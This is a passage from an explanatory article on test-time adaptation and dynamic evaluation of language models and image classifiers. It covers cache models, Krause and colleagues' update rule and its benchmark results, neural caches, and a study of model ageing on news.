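# Dynamic evaluation and test-time adaptation before large language models

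## What it means to update a model while it is in use

Test-time adaptation means updating a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives and without human labels for them. Engineers ordinarily train a model once, freeze it, and run the frozen version on all later inputs. Researchers began updating neural language models during use in 2010 and image classifiers around 2020. In both fields, models that kept learning often outperformed frozen versions of the same models, though the image classifiers sometimes did far worse. Some newer language models also change their weights during inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it), so the older experiments are relevant to them.

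### Weights, loss and the gradient step

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. An image classifier takes in the pixels of a photograph and computes one score per class, then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Training is a search for weights that give a low loss, a number that measures how bad those probabilities are. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, so it is 1 bit when the correct answer had probability 1/2, 2 bits when it had probability 1/4, and zero when it had probability 1.

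The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step moves all the weights slightly the other way:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate is a small number that the engineer picks. Training repeats the step many thousands of times, each time on a small batch of examples. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) point out in *Batch Normalization* that the gradient over a batch estimates the gradient over the whole training set, and that the estimate improves as the batch grows. A model that adapts on a single image therefore has only a poor estimate.

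Suppose a street camera's two-class classifier assigns a figure on the road a 60% probability of being a pedestrian and 40% of being a cyclist. The figure is a pedestrian. *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves, 2013) gives the gradient for this kind of output, using natural logarithms. For the correct class's score, the gradient is the predicted probability minus 1, and for any other class's score, it is the predicted probability. The gradient is therefore −0.4 for pedestrian and +0.4 for cyclist. A step against it raises the pedestrian score and lowers the cyclist score, and these changes shrink as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1. Someone must supply the correct label before this gradient can be computed.

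### A camera in fog

Now fog comes down on the street. The classifier has not changed, but it learned from clear photographs and now receives grey ones. This difference between the training data and the data in use is called a distribution shift, and it can have a large effect. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) reports that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, gets 23.9% of clean photographs wrong on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes. In *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023), a ResNet-50 got 75.6% of ImageNet photographs wrong under the heaviest setting of synthetic fog.

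Fog is a covariate shift because it changes how a pedestrian looks in an image but not the correct label. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, find that the large majority of test-time adaptation methods address covariate shifts. A label shift is a change in how often each class appears, as when someone moves the camera from a shopping street to a motorway, where it records mostly lorries.

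The fog figure comes from ImageNet-C, the benchmark that Hendrycks and Dietterich built and that most of the image experiments use. They took ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs and applied 15 types of corruption by program:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

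Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a much smaller benchmark with ten classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmarks are meant to measure how a model performs under conditions it was not trained on. They also supply one extra corruption per group for further experiments. The fog is artificial and generated separately for each image, so a good score on it is evidence about performance in real fog only to the extent that the two look alike.

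Accuracy figures from ImageNet-C are hard to interpret without the corruption severity. Niu and colleagues measured an unadapted ResNet-50 and found that its average accuracy over the 15 corruptions was 39.7% at severity 3 and 18.0% at severity 5. Accuracy varies as much with the type of corruption as with its severity. At severity 5, the same network scores 58.9% under changed brightness and 2.2% under Gaussian noise.

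### Where a training signal can come from

Labelled photographs of foggy streets could be used to retrain a camera's model that does badly in fog, but someone has to collect and label them, and in the meantime, as Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) write in *Tent*, "Inference must go on." Because the correct labels are missing when the model needs them, every method of test-time adaptation needs a substitute for them.

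With text the difficulty almost disappears, because a language model predicts the next word and then sees it. Graves notes that researchers usually test networks with fixed weights, but argues that where the inputs are themselves the targets, a network may legitimately adapt during the test, so long as it sees the test data only once. Dynamic evaluation does this by taking gradient steps on each stretch of text after the model has predicted it, when the score for that stretch is already settled. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, point out that the method does not carry over directly to supervised tasks in general. An image classifier, for example, does not see the correct class after making its prediction.

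For photographs, one substitute is an auxiliary task that a program can label automatically. For example, the program can rotate an image by 90 degrees and train the network to predict the angle, which the program already knows. Test-time training adapts a classifier by training it on a task like this. The labels are always correct, but the task is different from the one the user cares about, and learning to predict rotations is not guaranteed to help the classifier recognize pedestrians. Wang and colleagues warn that too much progress on such a task could interfere with the main one.

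The remaining source of training signal is the model's own predictions. A method can take the model's top class as a pseudo-label and train on it as if it were correct, or it can train the model to be more confident in what it already predicts. The second approach is called entropy minimization, and Wang and colleagues use it in their method Tent. Both signals concern the model's actual task, but they may be wrong. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, He and Tan (2023) call errors in pseudo-labels inevitable under a distribution shift.

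### Measuring prediction and confidence

A language model's loss on a text is the average cross-entropy per word. If a model gives the four words of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the losses are 1, 2, 2 and 3 bits, which average 2. Perplexity is 2 raised to that average, here 4, which means the model's predictions were as uncertain as an even choice among four words each time. Lower loss and perplexity mean that the model predicted the text better.

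Papers on models that predict one character at a time report bits per character instead of perplexity. Words in the test portion of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of Wall Street Journal text, average about 5.6 characters, so Graves gives the perplexity as roughly 2^(5.6 × bits per character). A model at 1.25 bits per character has a perplexity of about 2⁷, or 128 (Graves's table lists 126 because of rounding). Because the conversion is exponential, reducing bits per character by just 0.1 divides the perplexity by about 1.5.

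Both measures need the correct answer. Prediction entropy does not. It is the sum, over all classes, of −p log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the class, and it measures how widely the model spreads its bets. The camera's two classes show how it differs from cross-entropy (all figures in bits):

| Prediction (pedestrian / cyclist) | Entropy | Cross-entropy if it is a pedestrian | Cross-entropy if it is a cyclist |
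|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% / 10% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.08 | 0.01 | 6.64 |

Entropy falls down the table whether the object on the road is a pedestrian or a cyclist. If it is a pedestrian, the true loss falls too, but if it is a cyclist, the loss doubles between the second row and the third. Minimizing entropy therefore relies on the leading class usually being the right one. Wang and colleagues had evidence for this assumption, since their model's more confident predictions on corrupted images were also more often correct. They also recognized that the entropy of a single prediction can reach zero if the top class gets all the probability, even when that class is wrong. To guard against this, they optimize shared weights over whole batches of predictions.

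### Batch normalization

Much of this work on images relies on batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced to speed up training. Each layer of a classifier computes many features, which are numbers that respond to things like edges or textures. To put each feature on a standard scale, batch normalization computes the feature's mean and variance over the current batch (the batch statistics), subtracts the mean, and divides by the square root of the variance. It then multiplies the result by a learned scale and adds a learned shift, both of which are ordinary weights.

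Suppose an edge feature takes the values 2, 4 and 6 on three clear photographs. The mean is 4 and the standard deviation about 1.63, so the normalized values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Fog blurs the edges and lowers the values to 1, 2 and 3. Normalized with the clear-weather statistics, these become −1.84, −1.22 and −0.61, so the later layers receive values that suggest all three images have few edges. Normalized with the foggy batch's own statistics, they become −1.22, 0 and 1.22 again, though normalization would not remove the effect of real fog so exactly.

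Ioffe and Szegedy froze the batch normalization statistics after training because they wanted a model's output to "depend only on the input". With live batch statistics, it also depends on the other images in the batch, but accuracy can improve. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the statistics on as few as 32 images and raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%, without retraining. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) blends the training statistics with those of the test batch, using one setting to control the weight of each. Any method that adds gradient steps to re-estimated statistics ought to beat re-estimation alone as well as the frozen model, but papers do not always include the comparison with re-estimation.

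### Episodic and continual adaptation, and collapse

Episodic adaptation discards its changes after each input or sequence and starts the next from the source model, which is the trained model before any changes. A bad update can therefore spoil only one prediction, but Niu and colleagues point out that such methods cannot build on what they learned from earlier images. Continual adaptation keeps its changes for later inputs. It suits a camera that runs for months as fog turns to rain or dust gathers on the lens. *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) gives the example of a camera that sees the same cycle of light every day.

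Much of the early evidence on images falls between the two. Experimenters let a model adapt through all the images with one type of corruption, such as fog, at one severity, then restored the source weights before the next set. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, consider this setup of little relevance to realistic use, where nothing signals that a corruption has ended.

Press and colleagues define failure as collapse, which occurs when a model's accuracy falls below that of the same model without adaptation. This is the comparison that matters when deciding whether to turn adaptation on, since leaving the model alone takes no extra work.

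Other researchers use "collapse" more strictly. For Hoang and colleagues, a model has collapsed when it stops predicting some classes that still occur in the data, and they say that only resetting it to the source weights can cure this. *Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for a model that gives every image the same class. A classifier whose accuracy slips from 34% to 30% while it still uses all its classes has collapsed only by the earlier definition. If a model stops predicting one rare class out of a thousand, it has collapsed by Hoang and colleagues' definition but may still beat the source model.

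### What data each method may use

Fine-tuning and domain adaptation also fit a model to new conditions, and people easily confuse them with test-time adaptation. Wang and colleagues separate the settings by the data each needs. They call the original training data "source" data and the data from the new conditions "target" data.

| Setting | Source data | Target data | Loss in training | Loss in use |
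|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | none | inputs and labels | correct labels on target data | none |
| Domain adaptation | inputs and labels | inputs | correct labels on source data, plus a loss that compares source and target inputs | none |
| Test-time training | inputs and labels | inputs | correct labels and auxiliary task, both on source data | auxiliary task on target data |
| Fully test-time adaptation | none | inputs | unchanged | a loss on target inputs alone, such as entropy |

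Suppose a model trained on images taken in clear weather must now work in fog. Fine-tuning requires labeled foggy images. Domain adaptation doesn't require those labels, but it needs the foggy images while the original training data are still available, so someone has to anticipate the fog. Test-time training doesn't require anyone to anticipate the weather, but its designers must build an auxiliary task into the original training. Fully test-time adaptation requires only a trained model and the incoming images, so it suits a model whose owner will not or cannot share the training data.

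Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as test-time adaptation. Liang and colleagues include methods that make several passes over an entire unlabelled test set before predicting anything. Xiao and Snoek treat that as a separate problem, source-free domain adaptation, because the model adapts before inference rather than during it.

Dynamic evaluation has no row in the table. Like fully test-time adaptation, it learns from unlabelled inputs as they arrive, but it uses the same supervised loss as fine-tuning because the text itself supplies the labels. A language model can therefore continue its original training on new text, one segment at a time.

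## Dynamic evaluation of language models

Speech researchers were adapting language models to the text they were processing about twenty years before anyone did it with gradient steps on a neural network. A speech recognizer of the 1980s gave each candidate word two probabilities, one for how well it fitted the sound and one for how likely it was to follow the words before it. The second came from a language model, which was little more than a table of counts from a large training text. The counts never changed, so if someone dictated a letter about a lawsuit, the word "plaintiff" had the same low probability on its tenth appearance as on its first.

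### Cache models

Kuhn (1988), in *Speech Recognition and the Frequency of Recently Used Words*, hypothesized that a recently used word is more likely to come up again soon than its overall frequency suggests. Kuhn's model first estimated the next word's part of speech from those of the previous two words, then used the frequency of each word within that part of speech. Kuhn added a cache for each part of speech, holding up to 200 recent words of that kind. A word's cache probability is its share of the cache, and its final probability is a weighted average of that share and its fixed frequency in the training text. For example, if "plaintiff" makes up 6 of the last 200 nouns (3%) but only 0.01% of nouns in the training text, a cache weight of 0.2 raises its probability among nouns to about 0.6%, about sixty times the original.

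The cache's weight strongly affected the results of Kuhn's preliminary tests, which used samples of British prose and covered only singular nouns and prepositions. Compared with having no cache, a weight of 0.2 made the correct noun 2.3 times more probable on average, and a weight of 0.5 made it 2.0 times more probable. A weight of 0.9 made it 1.5 times less probable. Only 25.8% of nouns were in the cache when they came up, and for the rest the model relied on the fixed counts, which then had a weight of only 0.1. Prepositions were in their cache 64.7% of the time and became more probable at all three weights.

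*A Dynamic Language Model for Speech Recognition* (Jelinek, Merialdo and colleagues at IBM, 1991) extended the cache to pairs and triples of words and tested it in a working dictation system with a 20,000-word vocabulary. On seven dictated documents from an insurance company, a cache of 1,000 words cut perplexity from 262 to 202. On 14 memos and messages by five speakers, the cache reduced recognition errors by 10% on average. The reduction was 6% over the first 100 words of a document and 24% beyond the 500th word, as expected of a cache that starts empty.

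Two details of that experiment come up again with neural networks. First, lower perplexity did not reliably mean fewer recognition errors. Counting pairs and triples as well as single words lowered perplexity from 230 to 202 but barely changed the number of errors. Second, the speaker corrected the recognizer's mistakes before the words entered the cache, so a person was in effect supplying the labels.

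### A gradient step at every word

Mikolov, Karafiát and colleagues (2010), in *Recurrent neural network based language model*, replaced the table of counts with a recurrent network. The network reads one word at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that it recomputes from each new word and the previous state. The hidden state can in principle carry information about everything so far, but in practice it changes very quickly. Mikolov and colleagues argued that longer-term information, such as a person's name that recurs through a text, should be stored in the weights. They therefore kept training the network during the test, taking one gradient step after each word at a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and going through the test text only once.

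They compared this to a cache, which raises the probability of "dog" alone after seeing it many times. They expected a neural network to raise the probability of "cat" as well, because it represents related words with similar numbers. Nobody in this line of work tested this 2010 conjecture directly until 2018.

On Wall Street Journal text, three networks averaged together had a perplexity of 151 when frozen and 128 when they kept learning. A mixture of frozen and learning networks, with a higher learning rate of 0.3, reached 112. The effect on speech recognition was much smaller, as it had been for the elaborate caches at IBM, with the word error rate falling from 11.6% to 11.3%. On a second set of recordings, where the networks were combined with a count-based model, letting them learn raised the error rate from 15.5% to 16.3%. Mikolov and colleagues attributed this to the order of the sentences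 in that set, which were not consecutive, so the networks carried over context from unrelated sentences. On recordings of meetings, most of the gains were about half a percentage point or less.

The same paper warns that in speech recognition the model receives only the recognizer's best guess at the spoken words. A network that trains on its history therefore also trains on the recognizer's mistakes, and caches were already known to do poorly for this reason.

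In 2013, Graves tried dynamic evaluation on Wikipedia text kept in its original order. It reduced the network's loss from 1.67 to 1.33 bits per character, a much larger improvement than in the Wall Street Journal experiments. Graves thought this was probably because some words are common in one article and rare in others.

### Predict, score, update

Dynamic evaluation was largely a side topic in these papers, and their results varied. Krause and colleagues made it the main subject of a 2017 paper and published a revised version at a conference in 2018.

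1. Start from the trained weights, and cut the test text into short segments: five words each, or 20 characters for a model that predicts characters.
2. Predict every word in the segment with the current weights, and add the losses to the score.
3. Compute the gradient of the segment's loss, tracing it back no further than the start of the segment.
4. Update the weights, then go on to the next segment with the new weights and the hidden state as it stands.

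Mikolov and colleagues had in effect used segments of a single word. Longer segments give a more accurate gradient and need far fewer updates. The total computation is one ordinary pass through the text, one gradient computation, and a little extra to apply the updates.

Training on the test set normally makes a score worthless, but here the score for each segment is already settled when the update comes. The probability of a whole text is a product in which each segment depends only on what came before it:

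P(text) = P(segment 1) × P(segment 2 | segment 1) × P(segment 3 | segments 1 and 2) × …

A recurrent network with frozen weights carries information from earlier segments only in its hidden state. Dynamic evaluation also updates the weights on those segments. The network scores each segment before updating on it, so the product of the segment probabilities is still a proper probability for the text.

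Data compression offers a way to check that dynamic evaluation does not rely on text it has yet to predict. A program can compress a text to about as many bits as the model's total loss on it, provided that the decompressor can reproduce every prediction. Dynamic evaluation meets this condition because the decompressor, once it has recovered segment 1, can take the same gradient step as the compressor and arrive at the same weights for segment 2.

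A fair score requires both the single pass that Graves insisted on and a learning rate chosen using other text. Krause and colleagues chose theirs on a validation set, a portion of the data held out for such choices, and found that the learning rate was by far the most important setting. They suspected that careless tuning explained earlier mixed results. One group had reused the settings from ordinary training and got almost no improvement. Tuning on held-out text is reasonable for a benchmark, where validation and test text come from the same source, but it is harder when nobody knows what text will come next.

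### The update rule

The simplest update is the plain gradient step. Krause and colleagues added two things to it, a pull back toward the trained weights and a separate step size for every weight. For a single weight the full rule is:

new weight = current weight − η × gradient / (r + ε) + λ × (trained weight − current weight) × r / r̄

Here η is the learning rate, λ is a decay rate that sets the strength of the pull, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The quantity r measures the usual size of this weight's gradients as their root mean square over batches of the *training* data, and r̄ is the average of r over all the weights.

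Dividing by r scales each weight's gradient relative to its usual size, so all weights take steps of roughly comparable size. The idea comes from RMSprop, a common training method that keeps a running average of recent squared gradients. At the start of a test text there are no recent gradients to average, so Krause and colleagues collected gradients from the training data beforehand.

The pull toward the trained weights is a weight penalty that makes the effect of each old update fade exponentially. Krause and colleagues wanted the model to forget in this way because they assumed that the topic and style of a text keep changing, so that the last few paragraphs are a better guide than a passage from ten pages ago. They made the pull stronger for weights with a large r, because those weights have more influence on the network, and capped r / r̄ at 1/λ so that the pull could never overshoot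 the trained value.

Suppose a weight was 0.500 after training and is 0.520 after some adaptation. Let η be 0.002 and λ be 0.02, and ignore ε. The new segment gives a gradient of −0.2. This weight's usual gradient r is 0.1 and the average r̄ is 0.05, so r / r̄ is 2.

- The gradient step is −0.002 × (−0.2) / 0.1 = +0.0040.
- The pull is 0.02 × (0.500 − 0.520) × 2 = −0.0008.
- The new weight is 0.520 + 0.0040 − 0.0008 = 0.5232.

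If the following segments gave no gradient, the distance from 0.500 would shrink by 4% with each one and halve after 17 segments, or 85 words.

A second weight has the same values and the same gradient, but its usual gradient is 0.4, so −0.2 is not unusual. The step is only +0.0010 and the pull is −0.0032, so the weight moves back to 0.5178. Its distance from the trained value would halve in about four segments.

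### What each part of the rule contributed

In both versions of their work, Krause and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time. The 2017 version used a standard LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network with gates that help it hold information for longer. The 2018 version used AWD-LSTM, a more carefully regularized network that had recently set the record. The figures are perplexities on the test text.

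| Method | LSTM, Penn Treebank | AWD-LSTM, Penn Treebank | AWD-LSTM, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 85.6 | 57.7 | 66.1 |
| Gradient step at every word (the 2010 method) | 76.2 | 53.5 | 49.0 |
| Gradient step every five words | 75.6 | 53.3 | 48.8 |
| … with a pull toward the trained weights | 74.8 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| … with steps scaled by training gradients | 72.2 | 52.0 | 44.7 |
| … with the pull scaled as well (full rule) | 71.7 | 51.1 | 44.3 |

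The scores 51.1 and 44.3 were records at the time, but better models overtook them long ago. According to the authors, the first of these came within months and used their code. The rows are still interesting because they show that the old method, with a properly tuned learning rate, produced between two thirds and four fifths of the improvement. The refinements helped in every column, though their order of importance varied. Scaling the steps gave the largest gain of any refinement for the standard LSTM and one of the smallest for AWD-LSTM on Penn Treebank.

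WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia articles in their original order, with a vocabulary of 33,000 words against Penn Treebank's 10,000. The gain from dynamic evaluation was more than three times as large on WikiText-2, at 0.58 bits per word against 0.18. Krause and colleagues suggest that the richer vocabulary and unshuffled articles may explain the difference, which fits Graves's earlier view of Wikipedia and the trouble Mikolov and colleagues had with unordered sentences. The weaker network, a standard LSTM, gained the most. Its perplexity on WikiText-2 fell from 103.4 to 59.8, lower than the frozen AWD-LSTM's 66.1.

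### Single characters and a small set of weights

The Hutter Prize, set up in 2006, is a competition to compress the first 100 million bytes of English Wikipedia. Researchers also use this data to test models that predict one character at a time. Krause and colleagues trained a variant of the LSTM with 46 million weights on 90% of the data. Dynamic evaluation lowered its loss on the test portion from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character, also a record at the time. On text8, a version of the same data without markup, capitals or foreign scripts, the loss fell from 1.27 to 1.19.

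Changing all 46 million weights has a practical drawback. A server usually handles many texts in parallel with a single copy of the model, but after dynamic evaluation each text has a copy of its own. Krause and colleagues therefore tried leaving the original weights alone and adding a small matrix M, which starts at zero and changes the hidden state h at every step:

new h = h + M × h

When M acts on only 500 of the 2,800 numbers in the hidden state, it has 500 × 500 = 250,000 adjustable weights, about 0.5% of the total. This version reached 1.13 bits per character, keeping about two thirds of the improvement while using a small fraction of the memory.

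### The neural cache, a rival without gradient steps

*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (2016) introduced an alternative to dynamic evaluation that leaves the network's weights unchanged. It adapted the cache of the 1980s to neural networks. At each word, the neural cache stores the network's hidden state together with the word that came next. To predict a new word, it compares the current hidden state with the stored ones and raises the probability of words that followed similar states. It then mixes these probabilities with the network's own, much as Kuhn had done. The method needs no training and adds little computation. With a cache of the last 500 words, an LSTM's perplexity on Penn Treebank fell from 82.3 to 72.1.

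In separately published results, AWD-LSTM had perplexities of 52.8 on Penn Treebank and 52.0 on WikiText-2 with a neural cache, and 51.1 and 44.3 with dynamic evaluation. For the 2018 version of their paper, Krause and colleagues ran both methods on the same network and a larger collection of 17 million words, tuning the settings of each. The frozen network had a perplexity of 87.5, which the cache reduced to 75.1 and dynamic evaluation to 70.3. So most of the benefit came from knowing which words had turned up recently, which a simple list of stored states can supply.

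The rest may come from raising the probability of words that have not yet appeared, which a cache cannot do. To see whether gradient steps did this, Krause and colleagues took a passage about an actor's role in a theatre production, updated the network on the segment that contained "production", and computed the predictions at that point again. The log probability of "production" rose by 2.42, but it also rose by 1.29 for "construction", 1.27 for "recording" and 0.80 for "filming", none of which was the word in the text. This is the dog-and-cat effect from 2010. They show it for one place in one text, but report that they generally found it elsewhere too. The update spreads to words with similar representations in the network, whether they fit an article about an actor, like "filming", or don't, like "construction".

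A neural cache is also poorly suited to character-level models, since knowing that an "e" appeared recently barely helps predict the next character. The useful patterns are in how characters follow one another, and a cache cannot change how the network's hidden state evolves.

A cache can grow without changing what the model has learned. In *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017) stored millions of hidden states, keeping every past one, and used fast approximate search to find those similar to the current one. This significantly improved the perplexity of trained models on text unlike their training data, where test-time adaptation matters most.

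### Spanish from an English model

The tests on Wikipedia and newspaper text all used the same kind of text the model had trained on. To test a large distribution shift, Krause and colleagues took the character model trained on the Hutter Prize data, which contains very little Spanish, and ran it on Spanish proceedings of the European Parliament. They used 500 sequences of 10,000 characters each and kept the settings they had tuned for Wikipedia. For comparison, they did the same with 500 sequences from the Wikipedia test set.

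On both the Wikipedia and the Spanish text, the adapting model was clearly ahead of the frozen one after a few hundred characters. On Wikipedia its lead stopped growing at around 2,000 to 3,000 characters, roughly the length of a page. By then it had learned what it could about the local topic, and the pull toward the trained weights was erasing old updates as new ones came in. In Spanish the lead was much larger and was still growing at 10,000 characters, because the model was learning features of the whole language, such as common endings and spellings, that kept recurring in later text.

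Then they had both models continue a Spanish text for 300 characters. The frozen model finished the Spanish sentence with one word, then switched to English with Wikipedia markup. The adapted model kept writing Spanish-like text that mixed real words such as "Señora Presidente" and "presente" with invented ones such as "frónmida", "montembre" and "Adamirmidad". The invented words have Spanish endings and accents, but the sentences are meaningless. After 500 gradient steps on real Spanish, the model had learned what strings of Spanish letters look like, which was enough to lower its loss a great deal. The tables above report only loss and perplexity, which don't show whether generated text makes sense.

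Krause and colleagues did not measure how well the adapted model still predicted English. This did not matter for their purposes, because the adaptation was episodic, with each test starting from the trained weights.

### When a model trains on text it wrote itself

The adapted model kept learning while it generated those 300 characters. It generated a segment with its weights fixed, took a gradient step on that segment as if it were real text, and then generated the next one. Krause and colleagues expected this to make the output more consistent, because a pattern that had occurred once would be more likely to recur.

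The step looks the same as before, but the labels no longer come from outside. Take a model that gives "court" a probability of 60% as the next word and "judge" 40%. By the rule for cross-entropy gradients, the gradient for the score of "court" is −0.4 if "court" comes next and +0.6 if "judge" does. Suppose a person is writing and would use "court" 90% of the time. The average gradient is then

0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × 0.6 = −0.3

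and the steps raise the probability of "court" toward its true frequency. If the model draws the words from its own probabilities, "court" comes up 60% of the time, and the average is

0.6 × (−0.4) + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.

When a language model updates on text it has sampled itself, the updates average to zero, because that text contains no information about how people write. But each update still makes the word just written more likely. A chance run of "judge" shifts the probabilities toward "judge", and the text that follows comes from the shifted probabilities, so it does nothing to correct them. The model drifts faster if it always writes its most probable word, which amounts to training on pseudo-labels. The gradient is then negative every time, and the probability of a word such as "court" climbs toward 1 whatever a person would have written. In either case, only the pull toward the trained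 weights limits the drift.

The Spanish samples are too short to show whether this happens in practice. Each is 300 characters long, which at 20 characters per segment gives about 15 steps on the model's own text, after 500 steps on real Spanish.

A speech recognizer's transcript is machine output and contains mistakes, but it is based on a recording of what people said, so a language model can still learn from it. In *Recurrent Neural Network based Language Modeling in Meeting Recognition*, Kombrink, Mikolov and colleagues (2011) adapted a recurrent network to meetings without human transcripts and saw a noticeable improvement.

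### The same method on Transformers

By 2019 the best language models were Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw directly on earlier positions in the text instead of compressing the past into one hidden state. This raised the question of whether the gradient steps of dynamic evaluation would still help much, since attention might already pick up the style and vocabulary of the recent text.

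*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) tested dynamic evaluation on Transformer-XL, whose attention can also use internal states saved from earlier segments. In the character-level experiments, the model could look back over 3,800 characters, farther than the distance at which the LSTM's advantage on Wikipedia had levelled off.

| Test text | Frozen | Plain gradient steps | Full rule |
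|---|---|---|---|
| enwik8 (bits per character) | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.940 |
| text8 (bits per character) | 1.085 | 1.042 | 1.038 |
| WikiText-103 (perplexity) | 18.1 | 17.0 | 16.4 |

These results were also records at the time and have long since been beaten. The first row can be compared with the LSTM result because enwik8 is the Hutter Prize data under another name. The gain from dynamic evaluation had shrunk from 0.16 bits per character to 0.05, so attention evidently provided part of the same benefit, but not all of it. On the character data, plain gradient steps gave nearly all of the gain, and the more elaborate update rule added less than 0.01 bits per character.

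On WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles, the pull toward the trained weights brought no noticeable advantage on the validation text, so Krause and colleagues set it to zero. The pull was evidently unnecessary when the model adapted to correctly labelled text from the same source as its training data. The researchers noted that they had tested only this favourable case, and thought that Transformers might adapt less easily on their own when the test text differed from the training text.

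### Two years of news

Krause's experiments studied adaptation over pages of text. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) asked whether dynamic evaluation could keep a model up to date over years.

The first experiment measured how quickly a frozen model ages. A Transformer-XL with 287 million weights trained on text up to September 2017, then predicted 1,000 documents from each month of 2018 and 2019. A control model of the same design trained on an equal amount of text that ran to the end of 2019 but excluded the test documents. Because some months have longer or harder articles than others, the gap between the two models' perplexities in the same month measures ageing better than the older model's perplexity alone. That gap grew steadily with time. The older model did worst on proper nouns and numbers, and on names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi" whose place in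 the news had changed. A larger model, with 60% more weights, had lower perplexity throughout, but its performance relative to the control worsened at the same rate, and by late 2019 the smaller control predicted the documents better.

Dynamic evaluation then went through the test documents in order of publication. It took several plain gradient steps on each stretch of text, with no pull toward the trained weights. In the worked example above, such a pull halved an update's effect within 85 words, which suits a change of topic but would erase what the model had learned from last month's news. Here the changes accumulated for two years, which made this continual adaptation.

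| Test text | Older model, frozen | Older model, dynamic evaluation | Control, frozen | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.45 | 22.17 | 21.11 | 21% |
| CustomNews | 21.33 | 20.72 | 18.38 | 21% |
| Scientific abstracts | 23.07 | 20.98 | 21.38 | 124% |

On the two news collections, the method recovered about a fifth of the performance the model had lost as it aged. On scientific abstracts, the updated model outperformed the control after training on only about a week's worth of new abstracts.

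These percentages probably slightly overstate how well the method counters ageing. Dynamic evaluation also improves models that have not aged, as the earlier experiments showed, and Lazaridou and colleagues did not apply it to the control. Some of the gain may therefore be ordinary adaptation to the style of the test documents, which would help explain how a model with no training on recent science could beat one that had it. The rate at which the older model fell behind is better evidence about ageing. Dynamic evaluation slowed this rate significantly on WMT news and on the abstracts, but on both news collections the model was still falling further behind at the end of 2019.

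The average over all words also understates how much dynamic evaluation helped with words that had recently become common. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were frequent in the test documents but new or much rarer in the training text, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in an attack in England in 2018, and "Ardern", the name of New Zealand's new prime minister. On WMT news, dynamic evaluation lowered perplexity by 1% overall but by 40% on these words, from 110 to 66. Even at a word's first appearance in a document, perplexity fell from 695 to 357. Attention can copy a name from earlier in the same article, but at the first mention there is usually nothing to copy, so this improvement must have come largely from weights that had changed on earlier articles.

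As with the sparse version of 2017, updating a small part of the network was enough for much of this. Lazaridou and colleagues tried updating only the biases, which are constants that each layer adds to its outputs. The model has 198,000 biases, less than 0.1% of its weights.

| Weights updated | WMT news | CustomNews | Scientific abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.45 | 21.33 | 23.07 |
| Word embeddings (52 million) | 22.32 | 21.21 | 22.27 |
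| Biases (198,000) | 22.16 | 20.96 | 21.24 |
| All (287 million) | 22.17 | 20.72 | 20.98 |

Updating only the biases worked as well as updating the full model on WMT news and nearly as well on the abstracts, but it captured only about 60% of the gain on CustomNews. Updating only the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, worked less well on every dataset, even though they contain far more parameters than the biases. This is a little surprising if one assumes that keeping up with the news mainly means learning new words.

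Finally, Lazaridou and colleagues took the models they had updated through the end of 2019 and tested them on documents from before 2018. On both WMT news and the abstracts, the updated model was better than the frozen one on 2018 and 2019 but worse on earlier years, and it did worse the older the documents were. They call this catastrophic forgetting, the usual term for a network losing old knowledge as it learns new things, though they describe the decline as gentle. The older documents came from the model's original training data, so part of what it forgot may be text it had memorized.

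Lazaridou and colleagues chose the learning rates for dynamic evaluation on three months of text and used them on two years of text. The best rate for the abstracts was twenty times the best rate for WMT news, and they left open how to choose a rate in practice, without knowing what text is coming. They also measured dynamic evaluation only by perplexity. In a separate test, they asked frozen models who held which government office in 2019, and models whose training had ended earlier did much worse, but they did not test the updated model on those questions.

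## Test-time training with image rotation

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses image rotation as the auxiliary task. A program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network predicts which of the four rotations it used. When a new photograph arrives, the network is first trained on this task with that photograph and then classifies it.

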